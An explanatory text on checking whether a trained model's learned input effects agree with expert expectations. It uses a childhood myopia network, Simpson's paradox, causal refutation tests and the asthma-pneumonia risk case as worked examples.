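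**Heart failure.** The second data set covers 1,452 surgical patients with 84 inputs each. The output for heart failure rose with the variance of the patient's pulse, heart rate and blood oxygen during the operation. It also rose with direct bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver works poorly. Chen, Zhang and Qin suggest that patients with high bilirubin may have liver disease, which can lead to heart problems. But a failing heart can also damage the liver, in which case the high bilirubin would be a result of the heart failure. The researchers offered their explanation after seeing the curve, so the result can't count as a successful prediction.

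Pulse and heart rate are also nearly the same measurement, so changing the variance of one and leaving the other unchanged creates data that hardly any real patient could have.

The researchers also observe that values in the middle of an input's range have little effect, which they say is because such values are medically normal. But a steadily rising curve also often has an ACE close to zero near the middle of its range because of the baseline.

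### Opposite effects in different cases

A flat average curve can mean that an input has no effect on anyone, or that it raises the output for some cases and lowers it for others. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulate the second possibility with

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ × [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

The bracket equals 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The effect of X₂ is therefore +5 per unit in half the cases and −5 in the other half. A tree-based model fitted to 1,000 simulated cases produced an almost flat average curve for X₂.

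To remedy this, they plot a separate curve for each case, which they call an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. The direct method already produces these curves, so the tester only has to save the outputs before averaging them. In the simulation, the curves split into a rising group and a falling one.

Curves that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also subtract each curve's value at one end of the range, which makes them all start from zero. They did this for a model of Boston house prices, where the average predicted price fell slightly, if at all, as the homes in an area got older. The individual curves were nearly flat up to an age value of about 60 and then spread out in both directions. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms showed that the predicted price rose with age in areas where homes had more rooms than the median, and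 fell in areas where they had fewer.

Thousands of overlapping lines are unreadable, so for the myopia network it would help to report the share of children whose output rises. The output can rise for most children without rising on average. For example, if it rises by one percentage point for 90% of children and falls by nine points for the rest, the average change is zero. Whether this contradicts the prior depends on the prior's wording. It contradicts a prior that soda raises the population average, because the average did not rise, and also a prior that soda harms every child, because the output fell for 10% of them.

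Another option is to average the curves within groups. *Modeling Heterogeneity in Mode-Switching Behavior Under a Mobility-on-Demand Transit System* (2019) does this for travellers, grouping them by traits such as income, gender or how they currently commute. For time outdoors, the evidence from Shanghai suggests separate curves for hyperopic and premyopic children. The tester should choose the groups beforehand, because someone who tries enough groupings will probably find one where the effect has the expected sign.

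Chattopadhyay and colleagues prefer averages because an input's effect in a single case depends on that case's other inputs, which can hide how important the input is overall. That is a good reason to report the average, but a doctor using the network on one patient needs to know whether the effect reverses for patients like that one.

*RHALE* (2023) notes that individual curves are no more reliable than the average curve when inputs are correlated. So a few curves that turn the wrong way at the edge of the data are weak evidence of a real subgroup.

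### Scoring the agreement

Once the tester has a curve on the right scale, there are several ways to score how well it agrees with the expected one:

- **Sign** compares the direction of the change from one end of the range to the other.
- **Rank correlation** is 1 if the two curves put the input's values in the same order, and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.
- **Pearson correlation** measures how close the relationship between the two curves is to a straight line.
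- **Root mean square error (RMSE)** is the square root of the average squared gap between the curves.
- **Fréchet distance** is often explained with a person on one curve and a dog on the other. Both walk from start to finish without turning back, and the distance is the shortest leash that lets them do it.

In the following invented example, an expert expects the output for "myopic" at the five soda levels to be 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 percentage points higher than at the lowest level.

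| Network | Change at levels 1 to 5 | Sign | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | RMSE | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | Right | 1 | 1 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| Too strong | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 | Right | 1 | 1 | 9.8 | 16 |
| Wrong shape | 0, 1, 2, 3, 14 | Right | 1 | 0.83 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Slightly reversed | 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 | Wrong | −1 | −1 | 5.1 | 8.4 |

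The first two networks correlate perfectly with the expected curve, although one effect is twenty times too small and the other three times too large. Both kinds of correlation ignore magnitude, because they stay the same when a curve is multiplied by a positive number or moved up or down. Correlation also exaggerates the difference between the first network and the last. Their curves are never more than 0.8 points apart, and neither shows an effect if the minimum is three points, yet their correlations are 1 and −1.

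RMSE and Fréchet distance measure magnitude but can miss the direction. Both prefer the slightly reversed network to the one that is too strong.

The same thing happened with the cars in the study by Kancheti and colleagues. After ordinary training, the curve for weight had a Pearson correlation of 0.986 with its expected curve, while the curve for displacement ran in the wrong direction. Yet displacement was the better match by both RMSE (1.144, compared with 1.780 for weight) and Fréchet distance (0.566, compared with 9.453).

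Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so an RMSE of 1.780 means that at least one of the curves for weight is on another scale, such as logits. The expected curve may also contribute to the large error, since experts supplied only its general shape.

Fréchet distance is most useful when a curve has the right shape but is slightly out of place. If the expected output jumps by 10 percentage points between levels 3 and 4, and the network's jumps by 10 points between levels 2 and 3, the vertical gap at level 3 is 10 points. The Fréchet distance is only 1 if one soda level counts as much as one percentage point. Writing the probabilities as fractions changes the distance, so it means little unless the tester also reports how the axes were scaled.

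When a prior gives only a direction, the most informative figures are the total change, in percentage points, and the share of cases that move the expected way. When it gives a shape, correlation is also useful, but only if the total change exceeds the minimum. RMSE is useful when the expert has supplied magnitudes or expects the input to have no effect. If no effect is expected, correlation is undefined because the expected curve is flat, and Kancheti and colleagues leave it blank. Their ordinary network for predicting whether offenders will reoffend had RMSEs between 0.055 and 0.092 for its three race inputs, where the expected effect was zero.

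## A full example: a network that predicts childhood myopia

Jin and colleagues applied most of this procedure to a network, using data from real children. By their count, its learned effects agree with the medical literature on 11 of the 14 inputs they judged. Most of those 11 are eye measurements and traits such as height, gender and parents' eyesight. The network agrees with the literature on one of the four habits they judged.

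### The children and their records

The data come from the Anyang Childhood Eye Study, which examined children at school once a year from first to sixth grade, between 2011 and 2017. The children were 7.1 years old on average at the start. Jin and colleagues report a cohort of 3,112 and kept the 2,748 children (88.3%) with complete records. However, *Sleep Duration, Bedtime, and Myopia Progression in a 4-Year Follow-up*, which uses the same study, reports that 2,893 first-graders from 11 primary schools took part, a response rate of 93%, so 3,112 is probably the number of children invited. If so, 95% of those examined had complete records after six years, which is unusually high for a school study.

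A child counts as myopic if refraction reached −0.5 dioptres or below at any point in the six years. The inputs summarise the same six years. Jin and colleagues added up each child's habits, averaged pulse rate and most of the eye measurements, and turned refraction into a yearly rate of change. Gender and the number of parents with glasses come from the first visit.

The network therefore sorts children by a history that, for many of them, includes years after they became myopic, rather than forecasting myopia from what doctors know about a first-grader. If a child became myopic in second grade, their soda total includes four more years of drinking after that. If parents of newly myopic children cut down on sweet drinks, the myopia would lower those children's totals, and the network could learn from that alone to predict less myopia for children who drink more soda. Nobody has checked whether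 this happened in Anyang, but using only the habits recorded before a child became myopic would rule it out.

Some of the published ranges also don't fit the description of the inputs. Refraction runs from −5.4 to +8.7 dioptres, which is believable for refraction but not for a change per year. Soda runs from 1 to 5 times a week, which can't be a six-year total. The two measures of corneal curvature run from 38 to 71 and from 38 to 183, supposedly in millimetres, although the eyes are only 20 to 34 mm long. Values around 40 make sense as the cornea's focusing power in dioptres, but 183 is implausible in either unit and is probably a recording error.

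The expected sign in the test depends on whether corneal curvature is recorded as focusing power or as radius. A steeper cornea has a higher power but a smaller radius, so an expert who expects the myopia output to rise with power should expect it to fall with radius.

### How well the network predicts

The network has layers of 16, 12, 8 and 2 units, which give it 326 adjustable parameters. Jin and colleagues compared it with five standard methods on the same inputs. In the table below, sensitivity is the share of myopic children a model correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of non-myopic children it correctly identifies. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random myopic child a higher score than a random non-myopic one.

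| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.935 | 0.939 | 0.927 | 0.976 |
| Logistic regression | 0.935 | 0.941 | 0.926 | 0.977 |
| Random forest | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.977 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.936 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
| Support vector machine | 0.863 | 0.867 | 0.854 | 0.921 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.845 | 0.783 | 0.949 | 0.948 |

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common each class is, so we can calculate the share of myopic children, p, from these figures. For naive Bayes, 0.783p + 0.949(1 − p) = 0.845 gives p ≈ 0.63. A program that called every child myopic would therefore be right about 63% of the time.

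Logistic regression, with only 17 adjustable numbers, predicts as well as the network, so the extra layers don't improve the predictions. Jin and colleagues chose the network because it is a typical black box, which is a fair reason when the aim is to demonstrate a method of explanation. But they don't report the sign of logistic regression's single coefficient for soda, which would be an easy check. If that coefficient is negative too, the unexpected direction probably comes from the data and not from a peculiarity of the network.

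Much of the network's accuracy comes from refraction, since even the yearly rate of change in refraction nearly determines the label. For example, a child who starts at +1.0 dioptre and loses 0.3 a year reaches the myopia threshold after five years. Jin and colleagues don't report how well the network predicts myopia without refraction, so readers can't judge what it has learned from the other 15 inputs.

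### The sixteen inputs

The table shows which way the "myopic" output should move as each input rises, according to the literature Jin and colleagues cite, and which way they found it moves. "Implied" means that they give only a verdict, and the direction follows from it.

| Input | Range | Expected | Learned | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse rate | 52–140 beats a minute | Falls | Falls | Agrees |
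| Time outdoors | 0–57 hours | Falls | Falls | Agrees |
| Near work | 0–102 hours | Rises | Falls or flat (implied) | Disagrees |
| Carbonated drinks | 1–5 times a week | Rises | Falls | Disagrees |
| Eggs | 1–4 times a week | Rises | Rises, as described | Disagrees |
| White meat | 1–5 times a week | Not stated | Negligible | Not judged |
| Height | 97–143 cm | Rises | Rises | Agrees |
| Gender | 0 = girl, 1 = boy | Falls | Falls | Agrees |
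| Parents with glasses | 0–2 | Rises | Rises (implied) | Agrees |
| Near focusing ability | −5.1 to 2.2 dioptres | Not stated | Not stated | Agrees |
| Distance focusing ability | −6.6 to 4.4 dioptres | Not stated | Not stated | Agrees |
| Corneal curvature, first measure | 38–71 | Not stated | Not stated | Agrees |
| Corneal curvature, second measure | 38–183 | Not stated | Not stated | Agrees |
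| Red meat | 1–5 times a week | Inconclusive | Weak | Not judged |
| Eye length | 20–34 mm | Rises | Rises | Agrees |
| Refraction | −5.4 to 8.7 dioptres | Falls | Falls | Agrees |

The first six rows are the isolated units, the next eight the pure units and the last two the confounded ones.

The row for eggs contains a contradiction. Jin and colleagues write that eggs show the opposite pattern to soda, which would mean that eggs raise the "myopic" output, as they say the literature predicts. Yet in the same passage they call both trends inverted, and they list eggs among the mismatches again in their discussion. Either their description of the curve or their verdict must be wrong. The error makes little difference to the case against the network, because the evidence on eggs doesn't justify expecting either direction.

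For the four rows on focusing ability and corneal curvature, the main text reports whether the learned effect matches expert knowledge but gives neither the learned direction nor the one experts expect, so a reader can't check the comparison. For corneal curvature, the doubtful unit adds to the problem.

The main text also gives no effect sizes or confidence intervals for the isolated inputs, so readers can't tell whether the soda curve falls by 10 percentage points or by 0.1. The curves come from the Taylor shortcut, so even their signs need checking against direct averages. That check requires the children's records, which are available only on request because they contain patient data.

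### What 11 out of 14 is worth

If every learned effect had a random sign, the network would match at least 11 of 14 expected signs with probability

(364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 470 / 16,384 ≈ 2.9%

The four numbers in the bracket count the ways to get 11, 12, 13 and 14 matches. By the usual 5% standard, the network does better than coin-flipping.

That calculation treats the 14 inputs as independent tests, but three pairs overlap. The two measures of corneal curvature describe the same part of the eye, the two measures of focusing ability are closely related, and eye length largely determines refraction. Counting each pair once leaves 8 matches out of 11, and coin flips would produce at least that many 11% of the time. Dropping eye length and refraction altogether, because refraction defines the label, leaves 7 matches out of 10, and the probability rises to 17%.

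Doing better than random signs is also a very low standard for a network with 93% accuracy. Refraction carries so much information about the label that a network with the wrong sign for it would predict badly, so agreement on refraction adds no evidence beyond the accuracy figure.

The isolated inputs are a harder test because the network can predict well even if it gets their signs wrong. It scores 2 out of 5 on them, and coin-flipping would do at least that well 81% of the time. If the description of the egg curve is right and the verdict is wrong, the score rises to 3 out of 5, which is still no better than chance. Five inputs are too few to show that the network learned nothing about habits, but the overall score of 11 should not reassure a doctor about what it learned from them.

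Measurement may explain part of the difference. Instruments measured the children's eyes, but the data on habits came from questionnaires. Li and colleagues describe a pilot of the Anyang questionnaire in which answers given three weeks apart had an overall intraclass correlation of 0.63 (identical answers would give 1). Adding up six years of answers would remove much of the random error if a child's habits stayed the same, but it would not remove errors that repeat every year, such as parents understating how much soda their children drink.

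The five judgements also differ in how much they test:

- **Time outdoors** is the only one with randomised trials behind it, and the network agrees.
- **Near work** is a weak mismatch. Jin and colleagues cite *The Association between Near Work Activities and Myopia in Children* for the expected sign, but of the six longitudinal studies of myopia progression in that review, only two supported near work as a risk factor. Among the older Anyang pupils, Li and colleagues found that those with more than about four hours of near work a day had 0.89 times the odds of myopia of those with the least (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.20). A flat or slightly falling curve would fit those pupils well.
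- **Carbonated drinks** are the clearest mismatch, though the evidence for the expected sign is only weak to moderate.
- **Eggs** test nothing until someone can justify a sign.
- **Pulse rate** matches a guess.

Jin and colleagues present pulse as their example of a correctly learned effect. One of the four works they cite for it, *Effects of physical exercise on macular vessel density and choroidal thickness*, had 58 children cycle for 20 minutes. Among the 40 myopic children, the average heart rate rose from 79 to 138 beats a minute and was still 102 after half an hour's rest. These measurements show how the body responds to a bout of exercise, not whether a child whose pulse is usually fast is less likely to become myopic. One could argue for the opposite sign, since regular exercise tends to slow the resting pulse.

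Sha, Guo and colleagues (2026) have since provided more direct evidence in *Objective pulse wave amplitude as a potential systemic correlate in childhood myopia*, for which they recorded the pulse of 873 children in Shandong. The pulse wave lasted 0.69 seconds on average in myopic children and 0.68 in the others (P = 0.48), or about 87 and 88 beats a minute. The myopic children were more than a year older, and the pulse slows with age, so age alone should have given them a slower pulse, yet their pulse was barely slower. Their pulse was also weaker, after adjustment for age and several other factors. Sha and colleagues cite recent causal-inference findings that a faster pulse goes with less myopia, but their own comparison of pulse rates gives little support for this.

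### Eye length and refraction

Jin and colleagues divided each of these inputs into ten bands, once with equal widths and once with equal numbers of children. They report that equal widths gave the clearer trend.

Bands of equal width probably leave very few children in the upper half of the curve. Eye length ranges from 20 to 34 mm, so each band covers 1.4 mm and the top five start at 27 mm. Among the Anyang seventh-graders, who were older and so had longer eyes, Li and colleagues measured an average of 24.1 mm with a standard deviation of 1.1 mm. If eye length followed a bell curve with those values, only about 11 of the 2,748 children would fall in the top five bands combined. Half of the plotted curve may therefore depend on a few very long eyes or recording errors. The curve with equal numbers has about 275 children behind each point, so it is more reliable, even if it looks less tidy.

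Jin and colleagues also report an R score, which measures how much better a model explains differences in the effect between children than a single average effect would. A score of 0 means no improvement. Boosted trees alone scored 0.385, and adding random forests with one-eleventh of the total weight raised the score to 0.628. The main text doesn't explain why such a small addition produced such a surprisingly large gain. A high R score wouldn't settle the sign test, because it measures how well the model captures variation in the effect between children, not the effect's direction.

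### The five refutation tests

Jin and colleagues then put some of their estimates through five tests from DoWhy, a software library for causal analysis. Each test changes the data in a way that should have a predictable result.

| Test | Change to the data | A good estimate should | Error measured as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Draw a new sample from the same cases, with repeats | Stay about the same | Relative change |
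| Random common cause | Add a variable of pure noise as if it were a confounder | Stay about the same | Relative change |
| Data subset | Use a random part of the cases | Stay about the same | Relative change |
| Placebo treatment | Replace the input with random values | Drop to zero | Size of the new effect |
| Dummy outcome | Replace the outcome with random values | Drop to zero | Size of the new effect |

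For the pure units, every error was below 10%, and at least one test of each effect had an error of 1% or less. For eye length, the errors were lower when the bands held equal numbers of children, which is another reason to prefer that version. For refraction, they were lower when the bands had equal widths. The main text reports no refutation results for the six isolated inputs, which include soda, eggs and near work.

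The 10% limit is stricter for some tests than others. The first three errors are relative to the original estimate, but the last two are the size of the new effect. Suppose an input has an estimated effect of 0.04, and random values in its place also give 0.04. The error is then 4%, so the estimate passes even though the placebo's effect is as large as the real input's. This could matter for red meat, whose effect on eye length Jin and colleagues call marginal. Dividing the placebo effect by the original one would fix the problem.

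Passing all five tests also doesn't make an estimate causal. Suppose we regress drownings on ice cream sales and conclude that ice cream causes drowning. The slope stays about the same if we resample the days, use half of them, or add a column of noise. It falls close to zero if we shuffle the ice cream sales or replace the drownings with random numbers. The estimate passes every test, but the conclusion is false because the analysis leaves out hot weather.

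Sharma and Kiciman (2020), in *DoWhy*, describe the bootstrap and subset tests as checks on the estimation step alone. They also list a test that adds an invented confounder, related to both the treatment and the outcome, to see how strongly the estimate reacts. Jin and colleagues did not include that test among their five, though it would have been more informative about missing variables such as household income. They describe the random common cause test as indicating sensitivity to confounding, but that test adds a column of noise, which can't confound the input and the outcome because it is unrelated to both. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026), which applies three of the tests to driving data, is more careful and states that passing them "does not prove definitive causality".

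A more basic problem for a sign test is that the 15 effects tested for the pure units are links between inputs, such as height and eye length, and they describe the children. Replacing the trained network's weights with random ones would not change any of the 15 estimates or their test results, so the tests don't measure what the network learned.

None of the five tests uses the expected sign, so a falling soda curve could be stable across samples and still contradict the literature. An estimate that matches a mistaken prior would pass just as easily.

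### How the mismatches are explained

Jin and colleagues say a likely explanation is that children in different subgroups, such as age or socioeconomic groups, consumed different amounts of soda and eggs, and that this shaped what the network learned. They report no test of this explanation. The main text doesn't break consumption down by subgroup, and they did not retrain the network on more balanced data.

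The idea is plausible, but age is not the most promising candidate in this cohort, because all the children started in the same grade, aged 5.7 to 9.3. Household finances could matter more, and the network has no input for them. A first check would need only the existing records, and could compare soda intake and myopia across the 11 schools or between children with and without myopic parents. The explanation at first covers only two of the three mismatches, although the later discussion extends it to other inputs whose effects differ from the literature.

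### What Jin and colleagues claim

The paper claims that its framework shows how a network uses its inputs, that most of the effects it finds are clinically plausible, and that the refutation tests confirm the effects are robust. It also claims that the framework will work with other kinds of model, but it tests only one small network.

They describe the paths as attribution patterns inside a predictive model and write that the framework does not fully correct for confounding in the population. They warn against treating height as a direct or modifiable risk factor. They acknowledge that unobserved variables could distort the causal graph, that keeping only complete records could bias the sample, and that their regressions assume linear effects. They regard the mismatches as useful because a mismatch may expose a fault in the data or suggest a new hypothesis.

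In places they go beyond these limits, calling outdoor activity a causal precursor of myopia and suggesting that the model's outputs could guide changes in a child's lifestyle. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, whose method they use for the isolated inputs, set out only to measure an input's influence on a network's output. The method links time outdoors to less myopia, but it also links soda to less myopia, and that is not a reason to advise a child to drink more soda. The evidence for sending children outdoors comes from the randomised trials.

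## How uneven subgroups in the training data reverse a learned effect

Jin and colleagues suspect that their network learned the wrong sign for soda's effect because some subgroups of children drank more of it than others. A network can make this error even if soda does raise the risk of myopia and every record is correct.

### Two thousand children

Suppose researchers survey 1,000 younger and 1,000 older children. (The numbers are invented.)

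| Children | Drink soda often | Myopic among them | Drink soda rarely | Myopic among them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 800 | 176 (22%) | 200 | 36 (18%) | +4 points |
| Older | 200 | 124 (62%) | 800 | 464 (58%) | +4 points |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | −20 points |

Within each age group, myopia is 4 percentage points more common among the frequent drinkers than among the other children. When the age groups are combined, it is 20 points less common among the frequent drinkers, because 80% of them are younger children, who are much less often myopic.

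A network that receives soda but not age can at best output 30% for frequent drinkers and 50% for the others. The direct method then correctly shows that raising soda lowers the network's output by 20 points. A flexible network that also receives age can learn all four percentages. If it does, setting soda to "often" for all 2,000 children gives an average output of (22% + 62%) / 2 = 42%, and setting it to "rarely" gives (18% + 58%) / 2 = 38%, so the learned effect is +4 points.

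Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes two related paradoxes. In Yule's association paradox, pooling the groups produces an association that is absent within each group. If soda made no difference at either age, the frequent drinkers among the children above would still show 24 points less myopia. In the amalgamation paradox, pooling makes an association stronger or weaker than in any of the groups. If the older children were the frequent drinkers, the pooled difference would be +28 points, which has the right sign but is seven times too large.

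### What it takes to flip the sign

When there are two groups and soda has the same effect in both, the pooled difference is

effect within groups + (share of older children among frequent drinkers − share among the others) × risk gap

Among children with the same soda habit, myopia is 40 percentage points more common in older children than in younger ones. With this risk gap, the result is 4 + (0.20 − 0.80) × 40 = −20 percentage points.

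The distortion is a product, so it disappears if either factor is zero. If myopia were equally common among younger and older children, a difference in how much soda they drank would not distort the effect. An uneven distribution can therefore produce a wrong sign only if the subgroups also differ in risk and the model either lacks the subgroup variable or uses it poorly.

With a risk gap of 40 points, a true effect of 4 points reverses if the two shares differ by just over 10 percentage points. If 44% of the frequent drinkers and 56% of the others were older, few people would call the data skewed, but the pooled difference would be −0.8 points. With a risk gap of 10 points, the shares would have to differ by more than 40 percentage points. A tester can use this calculation to rule out candidates too weak to cause a reversal before retraining anything.

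Giving the network the subgroup variable may not help if the variable contains errors. Suppose the researchers record the wrong age group for a random 5% of the children. Of the 230 children recorded as younger who rarely drink soda, 40 are really older. In both recorded age groups, myopia is then 2.4 points less common among frequent soda drinkers than among rare drinkers, so the network still learns the wrong sign. An error rate of about 3% is enough to cancel the true effect, and at 20% the learned effect is −13.6 points.

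Other inputs can also stand in for a missing subgroup, as height gives some information about age. The link can be indirect. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025) reports that a network could tell men from women in images of calf muscle made with light and sound. Its AUC was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.94), nearly as high as for detecting arterial disease (0.79). But a stand-in that sorted children by age no better than that would remove little of the distortion in the soda example.

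As with any adjustment, the subgroup variable must not be a consequence of the tested input. Age meets this condition, but eye length may not.

### Other kinds of skew

Data can also be uneven because some values of an input are rare or absent. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports an extreme case among 14,199 pneumonia patients. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of them, because staff either hadn't measured it or assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. With no data in that range, a model's curve there is a guess, whether it is positive or negative.

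More data usually fixes this problem. In *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling*, Elleaume, Hebling Vieira and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which brain measurements are typical for a person's age and sex. They used training samples of between 5 and 692 healthy people, sometimes deliberately including too many young or old people, and tested every model on the same group. Including too many young people raised one measure of prediction error by 1.32 standard deviations, compared with only 0.17 for including ten men for every woman. The harm from including too many young people shrank as the sample grew.

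Extra data does not help with a missing subgroup variable. If researchers surveyed two million children in the same proportions as above, the pooled difference would still be −20 points, with a narrower confidence interval around it. (Elleaume and colleagues used a form of linear regression and measured how well it fitted, so their results do not show how often thin data reverses an effect.)

Selection into the dataset is harder to correct. In the runners example from Kancheti and colleagues, everyone in the training data is fit, runs a lot and eats a lot. A slightly broader dataset, with invented numbers, shows how selection can reverse an effect. Suppose eating a lot raises body mass index by 2, running lowers it by 6, and the four combinations below are equally common.

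| | Does not run | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Eats little | 24 | 18 |
| Eats a lot | 26 | 20 |

In the whole population, people who eat a lot have an average body mass index of 23, and people who eat little average 21. Suppose the dataset includes only people with an index below 25. This excludes the heavy eaters who don't run, so the remaining heavy eaters average 20, while the light eaters still average 21. A network trained on this dataset without an input for running will learn that eating more lowers body mass index.

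Adding running as an input helps only partly. The network can then learn that heavy eaters have a higher index among runners, but the data include no heavy eaters who don't run. Reweighting can't fill this gap because there are no records of such people to weight. Someone has to collect data on them or supply the missing knowledge in another way.

Sometimes the effect really differs between subgroups. In the pneumonia records, the risk of dying rises with age among patients without cancer but falls with age among patients with cancer. Caruana and colleagues attribute the fall to differences between childhood and adult cancers.

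When an input's effect differs between subgroups, its average effect depends on their sizes. If an input raises the risk by 10 points in 20% of children and lowers it by 5 points in the rest, the average effect is −2 points. If the two groups were equally large, it would be +2.5. Both averages are correct. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) separates this case from confounding by comparing the subgroups. If the effect has the same direction in every subgroup and the opposite direction only in the pooled data, the cause is confounding. If the direction differs between subgroups, the effect itself varies. Confounding and a varying effect can both occur in the same data.

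### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method that produced readable rules learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

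Caruana and colleagues explain that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The project's researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma input, but they could not tell what other similar patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression for use with patients. It also had the wrong sign for asthma, but they could see and change that single coefficient.

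The arithmetic resembles the soda example, with intensive care in place of age. But intensive care is a mediator, because asthma leads to it, whereas drinking soda does not change a child's age. In those hospitals, asthma may have lowered the overall risk of death because it brought patients better treatment. The doctors' prior was about patients who do not get that treatment. The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses its low scores to send people with asthma home, because they then lose the treatment that made the scores low. Adding treatment as an input would not solve this, because the hospital needs the prediction before it decides on the treatment.

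Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again with a newer type of model, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) measured these patterns using records from 78 American hospitals. Asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, chronic lung disease with 18%, and a history of chest pain with more than 30%. The results did not depend on the type of model.

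They also looked at newer intensive-care records that include treatments, which makes the explanation easier to check. The risk of death rises as blood sodium climbs above the healthy range, then starts to fall at 150 milliequivalents per litre, about the level at which doctors give much more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145. This pattern fits the explanation well, but the records are observational, so they can't prove that the treatment caused the drop.

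Lengerich and colleagues suggest interpreting a risk curve by its shape. When risk is lowest in the middle, that part of the curve is usually the healthy range. A curve that peaks in the middle and then falls often means that patients with the most extreme values receive the most treatment.

### Networks trained on skewed data on purpose

Researchers can show more directly that skew causes a learned effect by creating the skew themselves. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. They trained one on animals with a normal mix of fur colours, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. The table shows each network's accuracy on each kind of test picture.

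| Training pictures | Normal mix | Dark cats, light dogs | Light cats, dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mix | 90.7% | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 69.4% | 93.9% | 45.8% |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 70.9% | 48.5% | 92.8% |

Both networks trained on skewed data did very well on pictures like those they were trained on, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On pictures with the colours reversed, both did worse than chance.

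Penzel and Denzler then used an image-editing program to darken an animal's fur step by step. In their example image of a dog, darkening the fur flipped the predictions of both skewed networks, but the network trained on the normal mix still predicted "dog". Darkening the background did not flip any network's prediction.

They also measured the average size of the change in output per step. For fur colour, this was 0.0099 in the normal network and 0.0109 and 0.0110 in the skewed ones. A tester who looked only at these figures would think the three networks behaved almost alike. The measure ignores the direction of the change, which should differ most between a network that has seen only dark cats and one that has seen only dark dogs.

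The training data is a far more convincing explanation for the difference between the networks here than in the asthma case, because the researchers controlled the data. But they made fur colour match the label almost completely, and fur colour was also the input they tested. The experiment does not show how a network responds to a milder skew that works through a third variable, as age does in the soda example.

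### Setting a model's response beside its training data

Researchers who can't choose the training data can still compare it with the model's behaviour. *What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2021) is an early example. It applied the direct method to text, testing three language models that predicted diagnoses and deaths from hospital admission notes. The researchers changed the words for the patient's gender to make female, male and transgender versions of each of 9,829 test notes, then averaged the predictions for each version.

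Van Aken and colleagues then compared the results with how often each diagnosis occurred in the training notes. The differences between genders were about ten times larger in the training data than in the models' predictions. The researchers conclude that the models use gender as one factor among many. But the frequencies are associations, while the experiment measures a learned effect, so the two need not match even if the model has learned the data perfectly.

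All three models predicted a slightly lower risk of death when the note described a transgender patient. One predicted an average risk of 0.326, compared with 0.335 for women and 0.333 for men. Van Aken and colleagues think this is because most of the transgender patients in the training data were fairly young, which would make it confounding by age. But the training data contained only seven transgender patients, so the small sample could also explain the result, and seven cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

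The three models had learned from the same hospital notes, yet one reacted much more strongly to gender than the others. They had learned from different text beforehand, so skew in the final training data is only part of the explanation. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* (2026) describes a similar contrast in a newer test, which swapped the gendered words in 617 long-term care records. Google's Gemma model summarised the female versions in more emotional terms, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. The test did not compare the summaries with either model's training data, so it can't show whether skew caused the gap.

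### Testing whether skew is the cause

A tester who suspects that a missing subgroup has reversed an effect can check it as follows:

1. Cross-tabulate the input, the subgroup and the outcome, as in the soda table. Use the formula to predict how large the distortion should be.
2. Estimate the input's effect on the recorded outcomes within each subgroup.
3. Add the subgroup variable to the inputs, retrain the network several times, and measure the learned effect again.
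4. Leave the variable out, reweight the cases so that the input no longer depends on the subgroup, and retrain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the subgroup labels shuffled among the cases, as a control.

The second step needs the children's recorded outcomes because the existing network's curves can't show the problem. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) also recommends averaging the curves within groups, but this reveals only differences that the network has learned. The soda network without age as an input responds the same way to younger and older children, so its curve would fall by 20 points in both groups.

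If there is no obvious subgroup to try, the tester can search for one. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) presents a method that searches pairs of variables for trends that disappear or reverse when the data is split. The tester should confirm any subgroup it finds on records that were not used in the search.

For the fourth step, each case gets the weight

P(input value) × P(subgroup) / P(input value and subgroup together)

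In the soda example, half the children drink soda often, half are younger, and 40% are both. A younger child who drinks soda often therefore gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625, as does an older child who rarely drinks it. Younger children who rarely drink soda and older children who often do get a weight of 2.5. Each of the four groups now counts as 500 children, and a network without age as an input learns 42% for frequent drinkers and 38% for the others. Weighting reduces precision, because the 2,000 weighted children are only about as informative as 1,280 equally weighted ones.

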